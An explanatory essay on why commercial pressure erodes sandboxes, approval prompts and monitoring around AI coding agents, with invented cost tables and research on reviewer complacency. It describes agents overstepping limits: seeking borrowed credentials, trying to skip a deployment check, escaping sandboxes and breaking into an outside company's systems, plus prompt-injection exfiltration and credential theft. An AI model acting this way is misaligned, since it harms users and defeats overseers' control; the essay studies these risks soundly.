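# Commercial pressure to relax external AI safeguards as models appear more reliable

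## What are external safeguards on an AI system, and who decides to loosen them?

External safeguards are limits that companies building or using an AI model place around it, and they do not depend on the model's good behaviour. For example, software records and inspects what the model does, some actions wait for a person's permission, and a closed-off computing environment keeps the model away from other systems. These safeguards matter most for agents, which run commands, change files and take other actions to complete a task, rather than only returning text as a chatbot does. Safeguards use computing power, delay work and block some of it, and the people who use the models notice this every day. As models improve, the accidents that safeguards are meant to prevent become rarer, or seem to, and the pressure to loosen the safeguards grows.

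### One bug fix

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, to fix a checkout page that crashes when a customer enters an expired discount code. This session is imaginary, but the two things that go wrong in it are based on real incidents that Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

The agent starts inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what it can reach or change. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs to restrict both file and network access. An agent that an attacker had taken over could send out the engineer's login keys if its network access were unrestricted. If its file access were unrestricted, it could tamper with the system until it escaped the sandbox and gained network access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*,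 Codex starts with network access off and can usually touch only the current project. For most of the session, the engineer doesn't notice these limits as the agent reads the code, finds the faulty function, rewrites it and runs the tests.

Then one test fails with a login error, because it needs a database for which the agent has no password. The agent starts searching the machine's settings and configuration files for some other credential that might work. Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes it, allows reading, confines writing to the project and denies network access by default. So the search goes through. The sandbox stops the next step, the connection to the database with a borrowed password, and it does so whatever lay behind the attempt. Anthropic lists four possible causes of a dangerous action:

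- The agent is overeager and goes further than the user would approve.
- It misjudges what it is touching, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- An attacker has planted instructions in something it reads, which is known as prompt injection.
- It pursues a goal of its own.

A network boundary works the same way in all four cases, and nobody has to work out which one applies.

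The sandbox does not prevent harm inside its boundary. The agent could still break the discount function in a new way or delete a week of unsaved work in the project folder. A list of approved servers also doesn't restrict what the agent can do through those servers. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has to reach Anthropic's servers to function. An outside party reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload the user's other files, through those servers, to an attacker's account. All the traffic went to an approved address, so in Anthropic's summary, "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

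Once the fix is ready, the agent needs to deploy it to the company's test servers, which are outside the sandbox. Here it reaches an approval step, where it must wait for permission before acting. The engineer approves its request to run the deployment command, but the command's automatic pre-check fails. The agent then asks to run the command again with a flag that skips the check. An engineer who reads this second request will probably refuse it, and may know things the sandbox rules don't include, such as which other team uses the servers and why the check exists.

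Approval protects users only if they read each request carefully, though, and the two requests differ by a single flag. Users can also permit more than they realize. Anthropic warns in its security documentation that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's own account can, unless a sandbox also confines it. Sometimes an attacker deceives the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that, because the instruction came from the user, only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft.

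People or software monitor a model by inspecting its actions or reasoning, so that someone can notice harmful activity and stop it. In the bug-fix session, software logs the engineer's request, each command, each approval and each connection that the network rules refuse. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company uses such logs. When a security tool on an employee's computer raises an alert, a second AI system reviews the agent's log, including the original request and the approvals, and passes its analysis to the security team. At the shop, a similar reviewer could connect the credential search, the refused connection and the skipped check, which the sandbox and the approval step had handled one at a time. OpenAI added monitoring of whole sequences of actions in 2026, after failures during internal use of a model for long tasks (*Safety and alignment in an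 era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI argues that such monitoring has to assess what outcome a series of actions is working toward, as well as whether each action is allowed.

Reading a log afterwards cannot undo an upload, and the log may not show that anything went wrong. Anthropic notes that after planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their own security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine (a simulated computer) used to contain the agent.

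### Safeguards and good behaviour

At the login error, the agent could have stopped and asked the engineer for a password. If it does this because of how its developer (the company that trains the model) trained and selected it, it is showing trained trustworthiness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates safeguards that developers have "baked into the model parameters", the numbers that training adjusts, from external safeguards that monitor and control a system in use. Anthropic describes training as shaping what an agent tends to do and the environment as determining what it can do. An automated reviewer is a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. It is an external safeguard because it does not depend on the agent behaving well, although it makes mistakes of its own.

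A developer has reasons to want both trained trustworthiness and external safeguards. Trained trustworthiness applies wherever the model is used and doesn't interrupt anyone's work. It also covers work that can't be done in a sandbox, because some applications, as Bengio and colleagues point out, require a system to act directly in the world. External safeguards still hold when training has gone wrong in a way nobody has noticed. Neither is complete, so Bengio and colleagues suggest that preventing certain harms may take several layers, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

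The layers can also substitute for one another, which makes it harder to say what counts as loosening. Anthropic supplies a ready-made sandbox, an isolated environment where Claude Code can run unattended, without approval for each action. An engineer who turns off the approval prompts there is relying on the sandbox and needs no opinion about the model's character. A company that removes the sandbox, or stops reading the logs, because the model has behaved well so far is relying on the model's trained trustworthiness instead.

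Benchmark scores, meaning results on standard tests, are one source of confidence in a model's reliability. On a benchmark that measures resistance to prompt injection, Anthropic reports that attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. A score can also mislead because the model behaves differently in use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment. Tests are also incomplete. OpenAI paused access to its long-task model because of failures of a kind that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

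A clean record in real work avoids some of these problems, but it reflects both the model and its safeguards. At the shop, the sandbox refused the database connection, no harm followed, and the engineer could honestly count the session as trouble-free. Unless someone also counts refused attempts, the record looks the same whether the model never tried or tried and was blocked.

That leaves the developer's own assurances. Anthropic writes that it does not currently see the fourth cause in its list, an agent with a goal of its own, in practice, though it evaluates every model for it. The company is well placed to know, but it also sells the product, and customers have little means of checking. To its credit, Anthropic also reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and it warns that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions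 that nobody thought to write down. A model that makes fewer mistakes is therefore not necessarily less risky.

### Who can loosen what

The developer's decisions affect the most users, because it chooses the defaults. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's current documentation lists auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks actions instead of the user, as the built-in default for terminal sessions. An engineer who never opened the settings now works under different safeguards without having chosen them. Anthropic maintains that the reviewer is safer than a typical user who clicks through prompts, so whether the change loosens the safeguards is disputed. The developer also sets the rules for its own internal work, which customers rarely see. At Anthropic, Claude now routinely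 has enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access the company says it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

The next party is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to work, in this case the shop. Its administrators can set limits that employees cannot override. OpenAI uses this power to require that its own staff always run Codex in a sandbox, and Anthropic lets administrators forbid auto mode. Administrators can also use these controls to loosen limits. Garner Health used company settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

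Individual users loosen safeguards in smaller ways, but more often. In Claude Code's manual mode, a user can approve an action once or, as Anthropic puts it, "allow it from then on". Some prompts also let the user approve the command and switch the whole session to auto mode. Bypass mode removes the approval step for all but a handful of actions, which Claude Code still prompts for or refuses. In OpenAI's Codex, a user can set the approval policy to "never" and combine it with full access, which removes the file and network boundaries too. Some ways of loosening safeguards are deliberately blocked. For example, Claude Code ignores an instruction to start in bypass mode if it comes from a project's own settings file, so a downloaded project cannot switch off the prompts of whoever opens it.

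Some safeguards are loosened through an explicit decision, which people can date, defend or dispute. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, then moved the agent's controlling program out because any fault during the machine's startup made the product unusable. It kept code execution inside the machine and judged the loss of security minimal.

The engineer at the shop may loosen the approval step without ever deciding to loosen it overall. Tired of prompts, she lets the test command run without approval from then on. The following week she does the same for Python, the programming language the tests are written in. That exception is far broader, since a Python script can do almost anything she can do on the machine, and Anthropic regards such rules as practically equivalent to permission for any command. Each exception saves time on a harmless task, but together they leave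 little for the approval step to catch.

A lapse of attention leaves even less trace. The approval prompt still appears, but the engineer clicks yes without reading it. A security officer who audited the shop's configuration that day would find the approval step still enabled.

In all of these cases, whoever loosens the safeguard can point to a model that has caused no trouble. Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, and says that safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood while the possible damage grows with the agent's abilities and access. A model's reliability reduces only the likelihood, so it can make loosening a safeguard attractive without justifying it. Justifying it takes evidence about what would happen without the safeguard, and weeks without trouble while the safeguard is in place provide little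 of that evidence.

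## Why does a more reliable model make its safeguards look too expensive?

A safeguard that checks an agent's actions costs about the same whether the model behaves well or badly, because it has to check every action to find the harmful ones. Its benefit depends on how many harmful actions there are to stop. When a model improves, the benefit shrinks while the cost stays about the same, so a safeguard that was clearly worth having last year becomes hard to justify. Sometimes a company is right to drop it, and a short calculation shows when.

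### The break-even rule

A safeguard is worth keeping if

(rate of harmful actions) × (share caught) × (loss per harmful action) > cost per action

The left side is the average loss the safeguard prevents per action. The rate is how often the agent would do something harmful if nothing stopped it, which is hard to estimate when failures are few. The cost covers compute, waiting time and good work the safeguard blocks by mistake.

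The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the online shop from the bug-fix session runs an automated reviewer on its coding agent. One action in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer catches 80% of those, and each one that gets through costs $20,000 in lost sales and repairs. The reviewer then prevents an average loss of $1.60 per action and costs $0.40 per action, so the shop keeps it.

The shop now switches to a model ten times more reliable. The reviewer's benefit falls to $0.16 per action, well below its cost, so on these figures the shop should drop the reviewer.

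But a shop with a better model will probably give it more to do. Suppose the agent gets access to the live customer database and the payment system, where a harmful action costs $100,000. The benefit rises to $0.80, and the reviewer is worth keeping again. But if 60% of that loss falls on customers and other companies, and none of it comes back to the shop through lawsuits or lost business, the shop counts only $40,000 per harmful action. It therefore calculates a benefit of only $0.32 and drops a safeguard that is worth twice what it costs. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality.

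| Situation (invented figures) | Harmful actions | Loss the shop counts | Benefit per action | Cost per action | Shop's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | $1.60 | $0.40 | Keep |
| Model ten times more reliable | 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | $0.16 | $0.40 | Drop |
| Same model with wider access | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $0.80 | $0.40 | Keep |
| Wider access, 60% of the loss falls on outsiders | 1 in 100,000 | $40,000 | $0.32 | $0.40 | Drop |

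The reviewer breaks even when the model's failure rate equals the reviewer's cost divided by the product of the share of failures it catches and the loss from each failure. After the wider access, that rate is 1 in 200,000 if everyone's losses are counted, but 1 in 80,000 if only the shop's own are. If the model's failure rate is between those two, the shop saves money by dropping the reviewer even though other people need it.

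Improvements in reliability are easier to notice than growth in possible losses, because a new model is released with a name, a date and a set of test scores, while access tends to widen one permission at a time. Anthropic, for example, has said that Claude now routinely has access the company would have rejected a year earlier, which increases the losses a failure could cause.

The share of harmful actions the reviewer catches can also change. Anthropic warns that more capable models are better at finding routes around restrictions. If the reviewer caught only 30% of the new model's harmful actions, the reviewer's benefit with the wider access would be $0.30, and it would fail the test even with everyone's losses counted. That would be a reason to look for a better reviewer, since the losses this one was supposed to prevent would remain.

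Reliability also makes a safeguard more annoying, because a larger share of the actions it blocks are harmless. Suppose the reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions. In a million actions by the older model, it blocks 80 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one block in 126 is correct. With the newer model, it blocks 8 harmful actions and still about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one block in 1,250 is correct. The reviewer is as accurate as before, but an engineer whose work it keeps interrupting would have good reason to think it had become ten times worse.

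### What monitoring and review cost in practice

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, inference being the computation a trained model performs when it runs. The percentage varies substantially between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson explained that the figure reflects internal research, so it is a poor guide to what a customer would pay to monitor an agent in ordinary use.

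The compute goes into several stages of checking. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token (one of the small pieces of text a model produces in sequence) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. At 20% of the inference cost, monitoring an action that takes $2 of inference costs $0.40, the same as in the invented example. OpenAI pays this for harmless actions too.

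Delay is harder to quantify. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, OpenAI paused all runs of its frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra, an upcoming model, were still waiting for stronger protections. OpenAI writes that the security work "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research."

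OpenAI's new monitoring can also stop legitimate work if an alarm is false but hard to disprove. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI accepted all this while its models were becoming more capable, so improvement doesn't always lead to looser safeguards. In terms of the break-even rule, an incident had just raised the company's estimate of the losses a failure could cause. The case is weaker evidence of what happens after a long stretch without incidents, when nothing keeps that estimate high.

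A company can also make a safeguard cheaper instead of dropping it. OpenAI described such a design in October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Lightweight detectors screen most activity first and send whatever they flag to an AI reviewer. The reviewer also checks a random 5% of what the detectors pass, which helps to find behaviour they missed. OpenAI sends its frontier training runs and the traffic from its internal coding agents straight to the reviewer. At the imaginary shop, a reviewer that cost $0.15 per action would have been worth keeping even after the switch to the more reliable model, with no change in access.

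The human attention that safeguards need is harder to reduce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that have been accepted. Colleagues usually review a change before it is merged, so the review works as an approval step, although its main purpose is to find mistakes in the code.

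The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per developer reached the target in the tenth month. By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that went through automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

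The data suggest that human review thinned because reviewers had more code than they could read, not because they placed too much trust in AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. After the mandate, they drew about 9% more comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Money wasn't the constraint either, as the company set no limit on its tool budget and spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. The company's target figure reflected the speedup but not the thinning of human review.

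Open-source projects show something similar, though the evidence is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the AI repositories of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on how they write it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by people and AI closed without any explicit review. Approval was fastest and scrutiny lightest for developers with little ownership of the code, though one might expect reviewers to check their work most carefully.

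The evidence on quality at the software company gives less reason for alarm. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, both measures should have worsened as they reviewed less. The company may have been right to spend less human time on each change.

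He and colleagues caution against reading too much into this result. The company may apply its AI label more often to safer changes, a growing volume of work dilutes the share of reversals, and neither measure captures incidents, undetected defects or code that is hard to maintain. Reversals mostly reflect faults that somebody notices soon, which are likely to be common and minor, so they are weak evidence about rare, large losses.

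### A certain cost and an unseen benefit

The break-even rule assumes that somebody weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it prevents. But the people who decide whether to follow the precaution usually feel that burden every day, and most of them never experience the harm.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that computer users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally. In his example, an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours clearing up, which averages 0.98 seconds per user per day. A precaution that takes longer than that each day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. If the attack became ten times rarer, the limit would fall to about a tenth of a second. The limit for an approval prompt shrinks in the same way when the model behind it improves, and a tenth of a second is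 too little time to read a prompt.

Herley defends users' behaviour as well as explaining it. He calculated that if 180 million people online each spent an hour a year on precautions, those precautions would have to prevent about $2.6 billion in losses to be worthwhile, and he thought almost none of the advice he examined came close. Browsers warn users when a website's security certificate has a problem, and as far as he could determine, every such warning that users saw was a false alarm. Anyone who wants to keep a safeguard on an AI agent needs to be able to respond to this kind of calculation.

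Whether Herley's argument carries over to AI safeguards depends on the agent. The losses he considered were mostly modest and capped. US rules limited a bank customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days of discovery, and banks absorbed nearly all the rest. No such cap limits the damage an agent can do with access to a company's live systems. Herley also complained that scarce data on the frequency and severity of attacks made the benefit of security advice speculative, but with data that poor, the benefit could also be larger than anyone has shown.

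In Herley's banking cases, the user made the effort and the bank took the loss. Effort and loss are divided in much the same way between employees and employers. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The burdens and benefits to the individual employee were key factors. An engineer with a deadline spends her own time on an approval prompt that protects the company's database.

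The "budget" in their title is the limit on how much of this people will put up with before they start to comply less with security practices. Seventeen interviews are weak evidence for a general law, but *Comply or die is dead*, which analyzed interviews with 126 employees about why they didn't comply, also found a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

If people have a limited compliance budget, a company cannot judge its safeguards one at a time. A valuable approval step can fail because a dozen pointless prompts have already used up the engineer's patience. Removing those prompts would then make the company safer. Beautement and colleagues recommend something similar, that organisations use people's limited compliance where it matters most. Loosening some safeguards is therefore good security practice, provided somebody has worked out which prompts are pointless.

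The managers who pay for a safeguard have a different difficulty, which is showing that it prevented anything. If the shop gets through a year without incidents, its head of security can't easily show that the reviewer deserves any of the credit. Repenning and Sterman (2001) described this difficulty in the title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. They studied why most companies that adopt well-known improvement methods, such as lean production, get no significant results. They concluded that the problem lay in how a new effort interacts with the organisation's physical, economic, social and psychological structures, and had little to do with the specific technique.

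Rare, very large losses make the reviewer's benefit even harder to see. Suppose that after the shop widens the agent's access, 999 out of every 1,000 harmful actions cost $25,000 and the remaining one costs $75 million, for an average of about $100,000. If the shop switched the reviewer off and ran ten million actions, about 100 would be harmful, and there is roughly a 90% chance that none of them would be the $75 million disaster. The shop would then record an average loss of $25,000 per harmful action and estimate the reviewer's benefit at $0.20 per action, half its cost. The true benefit is $0.80, so the shop would make the wrong decision even though it had calculated honestly from its own data.

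One remedy is to test the safeguard on purpose. OpenAI simulated the Hugging Face incident and said its strengthened monitoring detected suspicious behaviour, according to NDTV Profit. Such a test gives managers evidence other than a year without incidents, though catching an attack the company has already studied is easier than catching a new one.

### When competition removes a safeguard

A company that counts its own losses correctly may still drop a safeguard it would like to keep, because keeping it gives a rival an advantage. In another example with invented figures, two firms sell competing AI agents, and each earns $12 million a year before any of the following. The safeguard costs $2 million a year in compute and slower work. A firm without it loses an average of $4 million a year to accidents that the safeguard would have prevented. If only one firm drops the safeguard, its faster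 and cheaper product takes $4 million of profit from the other.

| Yearly profit, in millions | Firm B keeps the safeguard | Firm B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the safeguard** | A earns $10, B earns $10 | A earns $6, B earns $12 |
| **Firm A drops it** | A earns $12, B earns $6 | A earns $8, B earns $8 |

If Firm B keeps the safeguard, Firm A earns $12 million by dropping it and $10 million by keeping it. If Firm B drops it, Firm A earns $8 million by dropping it too and $6 million by keeping it. Firm A earns more by dropping it in either case, and Firm B is in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms drop the safeguard and earn $8 million each, when they could have earned $10 million each by keeping it.

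This problem arises only when the accident losses that a firm bears itself are larger than the cost of the safeguard but smaller than that cost plus the profit the firm can take from a cautious rival. If the losses were smaller than the safeguard's cost, neither firm would want it. In the example, the losses must be between $2 million and $6 million.

A more reliable model can move both firms into this range. Suppose the accidents would once have cost each firm $7 million a year. A firm that dropped the safeguard alone would have earned $9 million instead of $10 million, so both kept it. Better models then reduce the losses to $4 million, and both firms drop the safeguard even though neither cares less about safety. If the losses fall further, to $1 million, both firms earn $11 million without the safeguard, which is more than they earned with it. Dropping it is then in both firms' interests,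 but outsiders may still be losing more than the safeguard would cost.

The table also assumes that each firm chooses once, without knowing what the other will do. Firms that compete for years can do better if each keeps its safeguard for as long as the other does. But each must be able to check that the other has kept its safeguard, and a company's internal monitoring is difficult to observe from outside.

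### Whether markets punish careless companies

Customers in the two-firm example reward speed and ignore safety, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that most AI markets will work this way. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that market forces will be the main reason people stay in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense."

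Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, came out ahead of Cruise, which deployed more aggressively, and Uber, whose self-driving unit was notoriously lax. They think the companies' safety records contributed to these results. But the sample is only four companies, including Tesla, whose outcome they leave open, and Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator took away its licence. The case is therefore better evidence that markets reward safety with a regulator in the background than that they do so alone, and Narayanan and Kapoor do want regulation to fill the gaps.

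They also call races to the bottom extremely common in the history of industry, with examples including steamboats, mining and meatpacking. These races happened, they say, because companies could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and because buyers and workers could not easily judge how safe a product or workplace was. The races ended when regulation made companies bear those costs.

This fits the two-firm example rather well. Liability raises the accident losses that a firm bears itself, and when those losses are $7 million a year, both firms keep the safeguard. Customers who can judge safety reduce the profit that a careless firm takes from a cautious one, and may even shift profit to the cautious firm. So the disagreement is mostly about who bears the loss in a particular market and how quickly anyone can trace it to the company responsible.

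Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a case where market discipline failed. After a car crash, it is fairly easy to blame the vehicle, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute which harms come from social media's recommendation algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

A company that drops its safeguards may or may not bear the losses its coding agents cause. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer knows within hours and knows whom to blame. But criminals might exploit a subtle security flaw two years after an agent wrote it, when many other people and agents have changed the same code, and that loss may never reach the company. The Hugging Face breach harmed an outsider but was traceable. OpenAI accepted expensive new controls afterward, which supports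 the market-discipline view, although the controls came too late to prevent the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to undermine one kind of safeguard, the requirement that a person approve every action. They argue that this requirement removes most of the benefit of automation, so in most cases either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe product takes the market. They are more hopeful about monitoring, audits and restricted access, which interrupt work less. Someone far more worried about AI could agree with them about approval steps and still doubt that monitoring will escape the same pressure, since it can use a fifth as much compute as the system it monitors.

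Their argument also relies on organisations giving AI systems consequential work only after they have performed well in less critical settings. This is sensible, and the imaginary shop did roughly this. But the shop's good record came from work where a harmful action cost $20,000, and it was weak evidence about the payment system.

Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it has. If the shop is worth $10 million and its agent causes $75 million of damage, customers and other businesses bear most of the loss whatever a court decides. Unless the law requires insurance, the shop has little financial reason to consider losses above $10 million when it decides whether to keep the reviewer.

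## Do people keep checking a system that is almost always right?

To work out whether a safeguard pays for itself, a company needs to know what share of harmful actions the safeguard catches. If the safeguard is software, the company can measure that share and expect it to hold until the software or the model changes. The share is harder to measure for a person who reads approval requests, because how carefully she reads depends on what she has read lately. People tend to check an automated system less when it is usually right, which psychologists call automation complacency, so a reviewer who has seen hundreds of harmless requests is likely to read the next one less carefully.

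### Four gauges and a green light

By 1976, NASA's reporting system for aircraft incidents had a category for complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they considered the first empirical evidence that complacency made people worse at catching failures. They used a computer flight simulation that Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had described in detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a study with 24 participants.

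Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge drifted from its normal position. If the software detected the drift, it lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. If it missed the drift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the problem and press the right key. The researchers told participants that the software was not completely reliable and instructed them to catch what it missed.

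For some participants, the software detected the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

Both groups completed twelve blocks over four sessions. They did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block the people with the alternating software caught significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with the constant-reliability software stayed low. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up. In the 1993 paper, which covers 40 people and two experiments, the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes of automation.

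Participants whose software caught 14 faults in 16 did about as well as those whose software caught 9, so the results don't quite show that people stop checking because a system is reliable. Within that range, people checked less well when the software behaved steadily, and the level of reliability made no significant difference, though with so few participants the study could have missed a moderate one. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem at 99% reliability or above, which they did not test. A coding agent is probably steady in this sense, since the same model does the same sort of work every day until its developer releases a new one.

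When participants had only the gauges to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the software's reliability varied. So people can watch a fairly reliable system, at least for a while, but they check it less when other work competes for their attention. An engineer using a coding agent nearly always has other work competing for her attention, because the reason to have the agent is to free her for that work.

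Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies that followed and reached the same conclusion about competing tasks. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Both groups also showed automation bias, the related tendency to accept a system's advice when it is wrong, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Telling engineers to pay more attention after a missed warning is therefore unlikely to help much.

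People are also more likely to overlook a failure when the automation misses a problem than when it raises a false alarm. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people supervise several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. They also did worse when the workload was high. A harmful command from a coding agent usually comes without an alarm, and the engineer sees it in the same box as all the earlier requests.

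### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when searching for them is their whole job. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner took this problem from radiology and studied it in the psychology laboratory in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in 50%. Untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

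Targets are even rarer in real screening. A radiologist reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in North America can expect three or four cancers in every 1,000 women. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this rate with laboratory tasks, where a target is typically present half the time.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) used the same images in two settings to test whether radiologists miss cancers simply because those cancers are hard to spot. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic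 than in the test session. The two settings also differed in other ways, since people in a test session know they are being tested, but the result fits the laboratory work closely.

Researchers have had little success in stopping people from missing rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried several changes, including having people search in pairs, forcing them to respond more slowly and mixing in more common targets. The only change that helped was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether their answers were right, but this also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test cases into the stream did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn". It also occurs in drivers,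 who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

The gauge experiments left open whether people check less well when a system is more reliable. The visual-search experiments suggest that they do, because people catch a smaller share of rare targets, and a more reliable model makes harmful requests rarer. An approval prompt also resembles a scan in that it stays on the screen until the person chooses to move on. But reading a command differs from finding a faint shape in an X-ray, because an engineer who reads a command that would delete the live customer database will probably understand it. The comparison therefore holds only if engineers stop reading the commands.

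### One dangerous prompt per tester

In 2026, Anthropic tested this question directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

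The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also counted the cases where the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

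The testers and the software reviewer together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through, a lower share than they refused overall. In this study, people were a poor backup for the software because they did worse on the commands it missed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The complacency experiments would predict this decline. The low starting rate is more surprising, because testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands before a long run of harmless prompts could have made them less careful. They may already have been in the habit of approving, since users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Some may not have recognised the danger,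 or may not have cared what happened to a test machine. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to make the swap. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

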